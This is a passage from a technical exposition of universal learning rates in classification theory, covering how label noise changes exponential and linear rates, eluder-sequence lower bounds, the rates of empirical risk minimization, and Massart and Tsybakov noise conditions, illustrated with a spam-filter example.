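Without total boundedness, a sequence of concepts whose errors approach the infimum may have no limit. Suppose message scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the kth concept labels each message with the kth binary digit of its score. Any two concepts disagree on half of all messages, so no subsequence converges. If a message with score x is spam with probability 3/4 − x/2, the kth concept has error 1/2 + 2^(-k-2). These errors approach 1/2, but no concept has error 1/2, and neither does any function that the concepts approximate arbitrarily well. This class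 has an infinite VCL tree.

A Bayes-realizable distribution would become realizable if we replaced every label by h\*(x), because concepts in H approximate h\* arbitrarily well. The game strategies of Bousquet and colleagues would therefore still work on the relabelled examples. Any classifier with zero error on the relabelled distribution would also reach the lowest possible error on the original one.

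The learner sees only the noisy labels, however, and a batch of noisy examples may match no concept in H. The realizable learner tests its batch size on held-out data, but that test relies on perfect labels, so it has to be replaced. For the super-root rate, the learner also has to predict from partial concept classes despite the noise. No known method reached even n^(-1/2) in that setting, so Hanneke and Moran had to develop a new one.

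## Why does noise turn an exponential rate into a nearly exponential one?

When two concepts differ only at rare points, the sample contains few examples of those points, so a few wrong labels can make the worse concept look better. In an infinite class, these points can be as rare as we like, and the rarer they are, the more slowly the chance of this mistake falls as the sample grows. Hanneke and Moran use this to prove that no infinite class has an exponential agnostic rate. For infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree, they also construct learners whose rates are as close to exponential as we like.

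### Eluder sequences

The lower bound uses an infinite eluder sequence, which every infinite class H contains. This is a sequence of labelled points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … such that, for every i, some concept hᵢ in H gives the first i − 1 points their labels but gives xᵢ the opposite of yᵢ. No label therefore follows from the earlier ones. We call hᵢ the ith witness.

For thresholds on the positive whole numbers, the points 1, 2, 3, … form such a sequence when all are labeled 0. The ith witness is the threshold at i, which labels scores below i as legitimate and score i as spam. For the finite cubes, we can list the points of all the blocks in any order and label them 0. The ith witness then assigns 1 to xᵢ alone.

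Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the finite version of these sequences in 2013, in work on reinforcement learning. Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, proved that every infinite class has an infinite sequence of this kind. The proof builds the sequence one point at a time, keeping infinitely many concepts that match the labels chosen so far. Any two of these concepts disagree at some point, and one such point becomes the next xᵢ. Infinitely many of them give xᵢ the same label, which becomes yᵢ. At least one gives it the other label, and that concept is the witness hᵢ.

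In a finite class, the longest eluder sequence has between log₂|H| and |H| − 1 points, so for ten concepts it has between four and nine. An infinite eluder sequence therefore exists exactly when the class is infinite. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) also uses this equivalence. By contrast, a class can have Littlestone trees of every finite depth without having an infinite one.

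### Two distributions that can produce the same sample

Fix a noise level β between 0 and 1/2. Under the distribution P₀, the point xⱼ has probability pⱼ = 2^(-j), and its label is yⱼ with probability 1 − β and the opposite otherwise. For each i, the distribution Pᵢ gives every point the same probability as P₀ does. Its labels have the same noise as under P₀ at the points before xᵢ, but from xᵢ on they follow the witness hᵢ without noise.

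Suppose β = 0.1 in the spam filter with whole-number scores. Under P₀, users mark 10 percent of the messages at every score as spam, so the best rule lets everything through. Under P₁₀, they mark 10 percent of the messages at each score below 10 and every message with a score of 10 or more, so the best rule is a cut-off at 10.

In a sample of 1,000 messages, about two have scores of 10 or more. If there are exactly two, users always mark both as spam under P₁₀, and do so with probability 0.01 under P₀. When this happens under P₀, the sample looks like one from P₁₀. A learner that chooses the cut-off 10 on such a sample from P₁₀ therefore also chooses it under P₀, where it is wrong.

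In general, let N be the number of training examples at xᵢ or later in the sequence. Under P₀, all N of them have the labels that hᵢ gives them with probability at least β^N. The labels of the whole sample are then distributed exactly as under Pᵢ. Since these points have total probability 2pᵢ, N is 2pᵢn on average, and by Chernoff's inequality it exceeds 4pᵢn with probability at most e^(−2pᵢn/3). A wrong label at xᵢ adds (1 − 2β)pᵢ to the excess error under P₀. Putting these together gives

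ex(n, P₀) ≥ (1 − 2β) · pᵢ · (1 − q − e^(−2pᵢn/3)) · β^(4pᵢn),

where q is the probability that the learner mislabels xᵢ after n examples from Pᵢ.

The bound is useful only if q is small, which requires the learner to do well under Pᵢ. If its excess error under some Pᵢ does not tend to zero, the learner has no rate on that Pᵢ, so the lower bound holds trivially. Otherwise, q tends to zero for every i, because each mistake at xᵢ adds at least pᵢ to the excess error under Pᵢ. So for every i there is a sample size nᵢ beyond which the expression in brackets is at least 1/2.

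### From many exponential bounds to one slower bound

For β = 0.1 and n ≥ nᵢ, the bound becomes 0.4 · 2^(-i) · 10^(−4n/2^i). The table shows this bound for three values of i.

| i | Extra examples that divide the bound by ten | Bound at n = 100,000 | Bound at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 10^(-12,502) | 10^(-125,002) |
| 10 | 256 | 10^(-394) | 10^(-3,910) |
| 15 | 8,192 | 10^(-17) | 10^(-127) |

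The lower bound in each row falls exponentially in n, but all the rows apply to the same distribution P₀. Suppose a learner's excess error under P₀ were at most C·e^(−cn). The lower bound in row i falls like e^(−aᵢn), where aᵢ = 4pᵢ·ln(1/β). Since aᵢ tends to zero as i grows, some aᵢ is below c. For that i, the lower bound exceeds C·e^(−cn) once n is large enough, which contradicts the assumption, so no exponential rate is possible.

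To get a single bound of the form e^(-ψ(n)), we let i grow with n. Hanneke and Moran take the largest i for which i ≤ √n and nᵢ ≤ n. The exponent is then

ψ(n) = ln(2/(1 − 2β)) + i·ln 2 + 4pᵢn·ln(1/β).

The first term is constant, and the second is at most √n·ln 2. The third is n times a factor that tends to zero, because i tends to infinity. So ψ(n)/n tends to zero, as the near-exponential rate requires. i has to grow slowly because nᵢ depends on the learner and may be very large. A learner that takes longer to do well under each Pᵢ makes i grow more slowly, which allows its error under P₀ to be closer to exponential.

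The argument fails when the labels have no noise (β = 0). A sample could then have come from either P₀ or Pᵢ only if it doesn't contain xᵢ, which has probability (1 − pᵢ)^n. A learner can therefore treat every such sample as if it came from P₀ and still have an exponential rate under each Pᵢ. With noise, every sample from Pᵢ could also have come from P₀, so a learner that always did this would fail under Pᵢ.

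Very little noise is enough to cause the slowdown. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples ln(1/β), and aᵢ still tends to zero. Each label in these distributions is wrong with probability at most β, so the slowdown does not depend on labels that are wrong almost half the time.

But there must be noise at the points where the witnesses leave the sequence. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* shows this with an infinite class for predicting numbers between 0 and 1 under squared error. The class contains the constants 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which accumulate only at 0. Labels with mean 0 must all equal 0, so they have no noise. For any other mean, a fixed gap separates the best constants from the rest. The class therefore has an exponential rate even though it is infinite.

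### Trying every labelling of a batch

To approach the exponential rate, Hanneke and Moran start from the game learner for perfect labels. On a Bayes-realizable distribution, the game learner would work if every point were labelled by the target function h\* from the previous section. h\* is unknown, but a batch of b points has only 2^b possible labellings, and h\* gives one of them. So their learner discards the actual labels in the batch and runs the game learner on all 2^b labellings.

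Suppose the best cut-off is 5, and a batch contains the scores 2, 5 and 9 with the noisy labels 1, 0 and 1. No threshold produces these labels. For simplicity, this example replaces the game learner with a rule that uses the lowest spam score as the cut-off. Given the noisy labels, the rule chooses 2. Over all eight possible labellings, it produces four classifiers: the cut-offs 2, 5 and 9, and the function that lets everything through. The correct cut-off comes from the labelling 0, 1, 1, which h\* would give. The learner can then use other labelled data to choose among the four classifiers.

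The technique is similar to one in an earlier paper. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, used it to show that any class that is learnable in the PAC sense with perfect labels is also learnable agnostically. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Draw one unlabelled sample and one labelled sample.
2. Run a learner for the realizable setting on every labelling of the unlabelled sample that H can produce.
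3. Output the resulting classifier with the fewest errors on the labelled sample.

One of the labellings comes from the best concept in H, and the realizable learner probably produces a classifier close to that concept when trained on this labelling. To reach excess error ε, the procedure needs as many unlabelled examples as the realizable learner needs for error ε/2. The number of labelled examples it needs is larger than this by a factor of order 1/ε², apart from a term for the confidence level.

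Earlier proofs of this equivalence usually required every concept's training error to be close to its true error rate at the same time. Hopkins and colleagues recall an example from Benedek and Itai where this is impossible. The points are uniform between 0 and 1, and each concept assigns 1 either to finitely many points or to all of them. With perfect labels, one example is enough, because a label of 1 almost certainly means that the correct concept assigns 1 everywhere. But if all labels are 1, the concept that assigns 1 only to the sampled points has no training errors and a true error rate of 1. Relabelling still works, because the one-example learner produces only the constants 0 and 1, and the labelled sample is enough to choose between them.

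For universal rates, Hanneke and Moran need a classifier whose excess error is exactly zero with high probability. They also can't relabel the whole sample as one batch, because a batch that large would have too many possible labellings for the remaining data to test reliably.

### The learner step by step

For a chosen function ψ that grows more slowly than n, the learner for Bayes-realizable distributions works as follows:

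1. Set aside a third of the sample for batches and another third for testing. For every b from 1 to n/3, cut the first third into batches of b examples, and run the game learner on all 2^b labellings of each batch.
2. For each batch, keep the classifier with the fewest errors on the second third.
3. Compare the kept classifiers with those from larger batches, and choose the smallest b for which at least nine tenths of them pass.
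4. Output the majority vote of the kept classifiers for this b.

The last third of the sample serves for the final comparison with a universally Bayes-consistent learner.

In step 3, a classifier fails if its test error exceeds that of some kept classifier from a larger batch size b′ by more than

2 · √(3(ψ(n) + b′ + ln n)/n).

This tolerance comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The test error of a classifier from a batch of size b is off by more than √(3(ψ(n) + b + ln n)/n) with probability at most 2e^(−2(ψ(n) + b + ln n)). The term b keeps the total probability small when we sum over the 2^b labellings, and ln n does the same for the number of batches. So with probability at least 1 − e^(−ψ(n)), every test error is within its tolerance.

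Let b\* be a batch size at which the game learner, given the labels of h\*, has zero error with probability above 0.99. Almost all batches of this size then produce at least one optimal classifier, one with the same error rate as h\*. Each batch produces only finitely many classifiers, so any suboptimal ones are worse by at least some positive gap. This gap varies from batch to batch, but it exceeds some fixed γ > 0 with probability above 0.99. Once the test errors are accurate to within γ/2, step 2 keeps an optimal classifier in almost every batch of size b\*.

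Optimal classifiers pass the comparison in step 3 because no other classifier has a lower true error rate, so the learner chooses b\* or a smaller size. Suppose a smaller size produces an optimal classifier with probability below 0.7. Then, for some ε > 0, a batch of this size has a probability above 1/5 of producing only classifiers that are worse than optimal by more than ε. When the tolerance falls below ε/2, such batches fail the comparison with size b\*. They almost certainly make up more than a tenth of all batches of this size, so the learner rejects the size.

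At the size the learner chooses, more than 60 percent of the kept classifiers are optimal. Except on a set of probability zero, optimal classifiers can differ from h\* only at points where the label is a fair coin toss, so every prediction there is equally good. The majority vote is therefore optimal too. For large n, the probability that any step fails, including the final comparison, is at most (4 + 2b\*)e^(-ψ(n)).

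### Why the tolerance costs the exact exponential

This learner for Bayes-realizable distributions loses the exact exponential rate in step 3. If it were given a sufficient batch size, it could skip this step, and its probability of failure would fall exponentially, with a constant that depends on the gap.

No fixed batch size is enough for all the distributions Pᵢ. The rule that uses the lowest spam score finds the cut-off i only if its batch contains a message with score i. Score 10 has probability 1/1,024, so a batch needs about 4,700 messages to include it with probability 0.99. For score 20, the batch needs about 4.8 million.

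The tolerance in step 3 must be large enough that an optimal classifier fails by chance with probability at most about e^(-ψ(n)), which by Hoeffding's inequality requires order √(ψ(n)/n). It must also eventually fall below the gap between optimal and other classifiers, which depends on P and can be arbitrarily small. It can meet both requirements on every distribution only if ψ(n)/n tends to zero. With ψ(n) = n/1,000, for example, the tolerance would never fall below 0.11. On a distribution with a smaller gap, the learner might keep accepting a batch size that is too small, however much data it had.

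A faster rate therefore needs a larger n before it applies. The table shows roughly how large n must be before √(3ψ(n)/n) falls below half the gap, ignoring the smaller terms.

| ψ(n) | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| n^0.5 | 1.4 million | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| n^0.75 | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^20 |
| n^0.9 | 6 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^50 |

The learner may succeed with smaller samples, but the proof gives no useful bound for them. The constant C in the definition of a universal rate can be chosen large enough that the rate holds for those sample sizes too.

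The gap is also unknown in a finite class, but ERM doesn't need a tolerance, so the gap affects only the constant c in e^(−cn). This result requires c to be allowed to depend on the labels as well as the points. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* notes that if the constants may depend only on the distribution of the points, even a class of two concepts can force the rate 1/√n.

With perfect labels, the batching learner doesn't need a tolerance either, because it can reject any classifier that makes a mistake on the test data. With noisy labels, even the best classifier may make 100 mistakes on 1,000 examples, so the learner must allow for chance differences between classifiers. A better test could reduce the sample sizes in the table, but the lower bound implies that no test can restore an exponential rate on every distribution.

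## Does choosing the concept with the fewest training errors reach the best rates?

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses a concept with the fewest training errors, reaches the best rates for finite classes. Its rate is exponential in both the realizable and agnostic settings, and no learner can do better if the class has at least three concepts. For infinite classes, ERM often does not reach the best rates. Part of the reason is that several concepts can tie for the fewest training errors, and different ERM rules may choose different ones.

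*Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* classifies the rates of empirical risk minimization (ERM) in the realizable setting, and Hanneke and Xu do the same in the agnostic setting. In both classifications, an upper bound must hold for every ERM rule, while a lower bound requires only one ERM rule that does badly on one distribution. The rates are therefore those of the worst ERM rule, and a well-chosen rule may do better.

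### A cut-off just above the highest score

Suppose scores and cut-offs are positive whole numbers, no message is spam, and score k has probability 2^(-k). If m is the highest score in the training data, every cut-off above m has no training errors. One ERM rule chooses the lowest of these, m + 1. Its expected error is the probability that a fresh message scores higher than all n training messages, which is about 0.72/n. But the class has an exponential rate. A learner that lets everything through until it sees spam, then uses the lowest spam score as its cut-off, makes no errors on this distribution. It is not an ERM rule, because no cut-off in H lets everything through.

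A more cautious cut-off, such as m² or 2^m, does not help. Given any ERM rule, take scores x₁ < x₂ < … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and make all the mail legitimate. Space the scores so widely that the rule's cut-off is at most x_(k+1) whenever it has seen at most 2^k messages and only the first k scores. This is possible because there are finitely many such samples. For n = 2^k, the sample contains only the first k scores with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is at least 1/4. In that case, the rule marks all later scores as spam, and these have total probability 1/n. Its expected error is therefore at least 1/(4n) for infinitely many n. The same argument applies to any learner that must output a cut-off in H.

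If we add the concept that lets everything through to H, an ERM rule can make the same predictions as the better learner and reach the exponential rate. But the rule that chooses m + 1 is still an ERM rule, so this class still has a linear rate under the classification.

### Four rates with perfect labels

Every infinite class has an infinite eluder sequence, so the worst ERM rule can learn no faster than the linear rate 1/n. Under a distribution that gives the ith point of the sequence probability 2^(-i), a sample may contain only the first t points. The witness for the next point then has no training errors, but its true error is at least 2^(-t-1). When the sample size n is 2^t, such a sample occurs with probability at least 1/4, so the worst ERM rule has expected error at least 1/(8n).

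Slower rates come from sequences with more structure. An infinite sequence of points is divided into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points, and a function h, called the centre, labels every point.

- In a **star-eluder sequence**, for every point in every block, some concept in H disagrees with h at that point but agrees with h on the rest of the block and on all earlier blocks.
- In a **VC-eluder sequence**, the concepts that agree with h on all earlier blocks shatter the next block.

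For every class of at least three concepts, *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* proves the following:

| Class | Realizable rate of ERM |
|---|---|
| Finite | e^(-n) |
| Infinite, with no infinite star-eluder sequence | 1/n |
| Infinite star-eluder sequence and finite VC dimension | log(n)/n |
| Infinite VC dimension | at least arbitrarily slow |

The last row doesn't mention infinite VC-eluder sequences because one exists exactly when the VC dimension is infinite. The words "at least" are there because some ERM rules fail even in the limit. This can happen with the class made up of all finite sets of real numbers and the concept that labels everything 1. If every label is 1 and the points are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an ERM rule can output the set of training points and have error 1 at every sample size. By contrast, Bousquet and colleagues note that every ERM rule succeeds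 in the limit for the class of all functions on the whole numbers, although no learner can guarantee a rate.

Thresholds on the real line are an example with a linear rate. If a threshold labels three scores as legitimate or spam, only the label of the highest legitimate score or the lowest spam score can be flipped alone so that some threshold still fits all three. At most two labels can therefore be flipped this way, so a star-eluder sequence cannot get past its second block. For a continuous distribution of scores, the rate also follows from a direct calculation. An ERM rule's error exceeds ε only if a sample of n scores misses a region of probability ε on one side of the correct cut-off. This has probability at most 2(1 − ε)^n, so the expected error is at most 2/(n + 1). No learner has a faster rate for this class, so every ERM rule is optimal.

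The singletons, the concepts that each mark one whole-number score as spam, are an example for the rate log(n)/n. The scores 1, 2, 3, … form a star-eluder sequence if h labels them all 0. Suppose no message is spam and there are K equally likely scores. A bad ERM rule marks an unseen score as spam, so its error stays at 1/K until the sample contains all K scores, which takes about K·ln K examples (the coupon collector's problem).

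We can combine groups of every size to get a lower bound on the error for a single distribution. For t = 1, 2, 3, …, let group t contain 2^t scores, each with probability 4^(-t). After 7.3 million examples, the tenth group still has an unseen score with probability 0.63, so the expected error is at least 4.4/n. After 15 trillion examples, the twentieth group makes the expected error at least 8.8/n. The multiple of 1/n grows in proportion to log n.

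Halfspaces in the plane have the same ERM rate, (log n)/n. A line can separate any one point on a circle from any finite number of others, so points on a circle form a star-eluder sequence. The optimal rate for halfspaces is 1/n, so ERM is slower by only a logarithmic factor.

The uniform theory uses a simpler criterion, the star number. A star set around a labelling h is a set in which each point has a concept that disagrees with h there and nowhere else in the set, and the star number is the size of the largest star set around any h. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* recounts that, for an infinite class of finite VC dimension, ERM's uniform rate is 1/n if the star number is finite and log(n)/n otherwise. The universal rate can be faster. Suppose block k has k points, and each concept labels 1 a single point of some block and all points of earlier blocks, and labels every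 other point 0. The star number is infinite, because each block is a star set around the all-0 labelling. But a single example labelled 0 rules out all but finitely many concepts, and no star set around the all-1 labelling has more than two points, so ERM's universal rate is 1/n.

The VC dimension can also overstate the constant in these rates. Suppose each concept labels 20 special scores in any way and marks exactly one of the other whole numbers. The VC dimension is 21, but only the marked number remains uncertain once the training data include every special score that has positive probability. The probability that one of these scores is still missing falls exponentially with the sample size n. The paper instead uses the VC-eluder dimension, which is the largest d for which there is an infinite VC-eluder sequence with blocks of constant size d. It is 1 in this example. The expected error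 of every ERM rule is at most a fixed constant times the VC-eluder dimension times log(n)/n, plus an exponentially small term that depends on P.

### An ERM rule slower than any given rate

Bousquet and colleagues had already shown how large ERM's loss can be. In their example, block i contains 2^i points, and each concept marks at least half the points of one block and no other points. As with the finite cubes, the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, so the optimal rate is exponential.

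Now suppose no point has label 1. A concept from a block can still have no training errors as long as the sample contains at most half of that block's points. The bad rule works through a list of blocks in order and outputs such a concept from the first block that still has one. For the target rate 1/log₂ n, the list can begin like this:

| Points in the block | Probability of the block | Sample size n | Expected error at least |
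|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1/2 | 256 | 1/8 |
| 65,536 | 1/4 | 65,536 | 1/16 |
| 2.1 billion | 1/8 | 4.3 billion | 1/32 |

In the second row, an average of 16,384 of the 65,536 examples fall in the block. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1/2, at most 32,768 do, so the sample misses at least half the block. In that case, the rule outputs a concept from this block or from an earlier, more probable one. Since the concept marks at least half of its block, its error is at least 1/8, so the expected error is at least 1/16. The same construction works for any rate that tends to zero, if the blocks are large enough. A learner that memorizes the points with label 1 and predicts 0 elsewhere makes no errors on any of these distributions.

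### Why the logarithm disappears with noisy labels

The agnostic classification has only three rates. Hanneke and Xu proved that, for every class of at least three concepts, ERM's rate is:

- e^(-n) if the class is finite.
- The super-root rate o(n^(-1/2)) if the class is infinite and has finite VC dimension.
- At least arbitrarily slow if the VC dimension is infinite.

Star-eluder sequences no longer matter in the agnostic setting, because near-ties cause larger errors than unseen points. At a million examples, ln(n)/n is 0.000014, while 1/√n is 0.001. Every infinite class has an ordinary eluder sequence, which is enough to produce near-ties.

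This happens, for example, with whole-number cut-offs. Suppose about 90 percent of messages score 1 and are always legitimate, while 10 percent score 2 and users mark 49.65 percent of these as spam. Messages with higher scores are nearly always legitimate and so rare that a sample of 10,000 usually contains none. The best rule lets every message through. But in about 40 percent of samples, most of the messages with score 2 are spam. If such a sample has no higher scores, every ERM rule chooses the cut-off 2, however it breaks ties. The excess error is then about 0.0007, which is 0.07/√n for n = 10,000.

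To prove the lower bound, Hanneke and Xu place such near-ties along an eluder sequence, where the two labels get closer and closer to equally likely. If a point has probability p and n examples don't settle which label is more likely there, choosing the wrong one adds on the order of p/√n to the excess error. The probabilities p must tend to zero along the sequence, but they can do so arbitrarily slowly relative to n. The excess error is therefore 1/√n times a factor that can tend to zero just as slowly.

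The upper bound uses a localization argument. Chance differences between two concepts' training errors come only from points where they disagree. If they disagree with probability s, these differences are at most of order √(s·log(1/s)/n) for fixed VC dimension, apart from smaller terms. As n grows, ERM's output gets closer to concepts with nearly the lowest error, so s and s·log(1/s) both tend to zero. The rate is therefore faster than n^(-1/2) despite the logarithm.

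Hanneke and Moran's near-exponential learner avoids most mistakes at near-ties because it tolerates small differences in test error. ERM has no such tolerance, so when the concepts are whole-number cut-offs, it follows every small majority in the training data.

The table sets the worst ERM rule beside the best learner for each class.

| Class | Realizable, ERM | Realizable, best | Agnostic, ERM | Agnostic, best |
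|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, three or more concepts | e^(-n) | e^(-n) | e^(-n) | e^(-n) |
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1/n | e^(-n) | o(n^(-1/2)) | e^(-o(n)) |
| Singletons on the whole numbers | log(n)/n | e^(-n) | o(n^(-1/2)) | e^(-o(n)) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(-1/2)) | o(n^(-1/2)) |
| Halfspaces in the plane | log(n)/n | 1/n | o(n^(-1/2)) | o(n^(-1/2)) |
| Finite cubes | arbitrarily slow | e^(-n) | arbitrarily slow | e^(-o(n)) |
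| Finite cubes and real thresholds | arbitrarily slow | 1/n | arbitrarily slow | o(n^(-1/2)) |

### Fixing the target or the Bayes classifier

ERM's slow rates on a class may come from only a few targets. With whole-number cut-offs and perfect labels, only the target that lets everything through causes the linear rate. If some mail is spam and some legitimate mail scores below it, let p be the probability of the lowest spam score and q that of the highest legitimate score. Once the sample contains both scores, every ERM rule has zero error, so the expected error is at most (1 − p)^n + (1 − q)^n.

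*Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* extends this to all classes. In the realizable setting, the rate for a fixed target h\* depends on which infinite sequences are centred at h\*. The rate is exponential if there is no eluder sequence, linear if there is an eluder sequence but no star-eluder sequence, log(n)/n if there is a star-eluder sequence but no VC-eluder sequence, and at least arbitrarily slow if there is a VC-eluder sequence.

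With noisy labels this criterion fails, because one distribution can have several targets. Hanneke and Xu call h\* a target if it has the lowest error in the class and concepts in H approximate it arbitrarily well. In their example, concept A marks only messages with score 0 as spam, concept B marks all messages except those with score 0, and each of the other concepts marks messages with score 0 and one more score. Half of all messages score 0. Suppose 40 percent of these are spam, as are 40 percent of the rest, with the share of spam approaching half as scores get rarer. A and B both have error 1/2, so both are targets. An infinite eluder sequence is centred at A, but none is centred at B. ERM can choose one of the concepts that mark an extra score instead of A, so having no infinite eluder sequence centred at B does not guarantee an exponential rate.

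The correct conditions for a fixed target h\* concern the error rates of the concepts in H. For classes with the universal Glivenko–Cantelli property and at least three concepts, the target-dependent rates are:

- Exponential if, on every distribution with target h\*, a positive gap separates the lowest error from all higher error rates in H.
- Super-root if this fails but, on every such distribution, the concepts whose error exceeds the lowest by a small enough positive amount form a class of finite VC dimension.
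- At least arbitrarily slow if the second condition fails too.

For example, if we add the concept that labels everything 1 to the finite cubes, the class as a whole still has arbitrarily slow ERM rates. But when the new concept is a target, the second condition holds and ERM converges at least as fast as the super-root rate.

These conditions are hard to check because they refer to every distribution with a given target. If we fix the Bayes classifier instead, we can again use a criterion based on sequences. Over all distributions with a given Bayes classifier, ERM's rate is exponential if no infinite eluder sequence is centred at that classifier. The rate is super-root if there is such a sequence but no infinite VC-eluder sequence, and at least arbitrarily slow if there is an infinite VC-eluder sequence. In the example with A and B, the Bayes classifier lets everything through. The scores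 1, 2, 3, … form an infinite eluder sequence centred at it, so the criterion correctly gives the super-root rate.

For whole-number cut-offs, an infinite eluder sequence is centred at a classifier exactly when the classifier marks infinitely many scores as not spam, because a single spam label rules out all but finitely many cut-offs. If the Bayes classifier marks all scores from 10 upwards as spam, no such sequence is centred at it, so ERM has an exponential rate even with noisy labels. The best learner's near-exponential guarantee is slower on these distributions, but it also holds for distributions on which ERM has only the super-root rate.

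### Does ERM do better in the agnostic setting?

In the uniform theory, ERM's rate can be a logarithmic factor worse than optimal in the realizable setting, but it is optimal in the agnostic setting. The same difference appears in the universal theory for some classes, such as halfspaces in the plane. More generally, for every class that has finite VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone tree, ERM's agnostic rate is optimal, but its realizable rate may include an extra logarithmic factor.

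For infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree, ERM is suboptimal in both settings, and its rate is worse than the best rate by much more than a logarithmic factor. The same is true of classes that have infinite VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree. ERM can be arbitrarily slow on these classes, although other learners reach 1/n with perfect labels and the super-root rate with noisy ones.

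Requiring the learner to output a concept in H explains only some of this loss. The requirement rules out exponential rates for whole-number cut-offs. But if we add to the singletons the concept that lets everything through, a proper learner can output that concept until it sees spam and then switch to the matching singleton. This gives an exponential rate with perfect labels. Hanneke and Xu report a proper learner for singletons with a near-exponential agnostic rate, far faster than ERM's. They leave open which rates proper learners can reach in general.

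## What happens between perfect labels and arbitrary noise?

Label noise slows learning for two groups of classes. Infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree lose their exact exponential rate. Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree slow from 1/n to a rate only slightly faster than 1/√n. The hard distributions that cause these two slowdowns contain different kinds of noise, and two standard conditions, Massart noise and Tsybakov's condition, help distinguish these kinds of noise.

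### Two limits on the noise

Let η(x) be the probability that a message at x is spam. The Bayes classifier predicts the more likely label, and |η(x) − 1/2| measures how far the labels at x are from an even split. It is 0.4 if 90 percent of the messages at x have the same label, and 0 if half are spam.

Under Massart noise, there is a γ > 0 such that |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ at every x. This means that noise flips each correct label with a probability that is at most 1/2 − γ but may vary from point to point. Users who mislabel 10 percent of the messages at every score produce Massart noise with γ = 0.4.

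Tsybakov's condition allows labels arbitrarily close to coin tosses but limits how common they are. It requires constants C and α for which

P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and a message with score x is spam with probability x. Then a fraction 2t of the messages have a spam probability within t of 1/2, so α = 1. If the spam probability changes more steeply near the score 1/2, α is larger. Every distribution satisfies the condition with α = 0. Massart noise satisfies it for every α, so we can treat it as the case α = ∞.

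Massart noise is a strong assumption, which *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) illustrates with logistic regression. In that model, η(x) rises smoothly through 1/2 as x crosses a boundary. Massart noise requires a strip around the boundary to contain no points, whereas Tsybakov's condition only requires points near the boundary to be rare.

### Why clearer labels give faster uniform rates

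Suppose a classifier h has excess error E relative to the Bayes classifier, and the two disagree with probability s. As in the previous section's localization argument, the difference between their training errors varies around E by chance, with fluctuations of order √(s/n). ERM is likely to select h over the Bayes classifier only if E is at most of order √(s/n).

Without any condition on the noise, s can be close to 1 even when E is tiny, so E can be as large as about 1/√n. Under Massart noise, each disagreement raises the expected error at that point by at least 2γ, so s is at most E/(2γ). This bounds the variance of the comparison, which *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* identifies as the key to the fast rate. Substituting the bound on s into E ≤ √(s/n) gives E ≤ 1/(2γn). For γ = 0.4, detecting an excess error of 0.001 therefore takes on the order of 1,250 examples,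 compared with a million when labels can be close to coin tosses.

Under Tsybakov's condition, at most C·t^α of the disagreement lies within t of a coin toss, and the rest costs at least 2t per unit of probability. Choosing t so that C·t^α = s/2 shows that E is at least of order s^(1+1/α). Combining this with E ≤ √(s/n) gives

E of order n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) at most.

The same exponents hold for a whole class of finite VC dimension d that contains the Bayes classifier. Under Massart noise, ERM's excess error is at most of order d/(γn) times a logarithmic factor. Under Tsybakov's condition, the optimal uniform rate is (d/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)), with constants that depend on C and α. The table omits d, the constants and the logarithm.

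| α | Uniform rate | Value at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no restriction) | n^(-1/2) | 0.001 |
| 1 | n^(-2/3) | 0.0001 |
| ∞ (Massart noise) | 1/n | 0.000001 |

Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec proved the upper bound for ERM in 2006, but under Tsybakov's condition it exceeded the best lower bound by a logarithmic factor. Twenty years later, Hanneke, Wang and Xu removed this factor for large enough samples. Their learner divides the instance space into regions with different noise levels, runs ERM in each region, and outputs a concept in H that does nearly as well as ERM in every region. With n/d = 100,000, it uses only six noise levels. The learner is proper and still reaches the optimal rate, which proper learners in general cannot do with perfect labels.

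### Bounded noise does not restore the exponential rate

Even with perfect labels, uniform rates are no faster than 1/n for classes of at least three concepts, so they cannot show how noise affects exponential rates. For universal rates, Hanneke and Moran note that their near-exponential lower bound holds even under Massart noise. In the hard distributions behind this bound, each label is flipped with at most a fixed probability, which can be as small as 0.001. Massart noise with γ = 0.499 therefore does not guarantee an exponential rate.

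The result also depends on whether the Bayes classifier belongs to H or concepts in H only approximate it. For whole-number cut-offs, the hard distribution's Bayes classifier lets every message through, which no cut-off does. If the Bayes classifier is a cut-off, ERM has an exponential rate even with noise, as the previous section explained.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu use the stricter definition of Massart noise, which requires the Bayes classifier to belong to H. Even under this definition, some infinite classes do not have exponential rates. If we expand the class of whole-number cut-offs to include the concept that lets everything through, the same hard distributions satisfy the stricter definition, so the lower bound still applies.

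### The loss of the linear rate needs near-ties

The super-root lower bound uses much noisier labels. Hanneke and Moran choose a random branch of an infinite Littlestone tree, as in the realizable proof, but make each label on the branch only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Let R be the target rate. The point at depth k has probability p_k, and its label is correct with probability

1/2 + R(n_k)/(2p_k),

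where n_k is a sample size at which the learner should still be unsure of this label. A wrong prediction at the point adds R(n_k) to the excess error. Averaged over branches, the learner makes this mistake with probability at least 1/30, and Fatou's lemma again provides one branch that works for infinitely many k.

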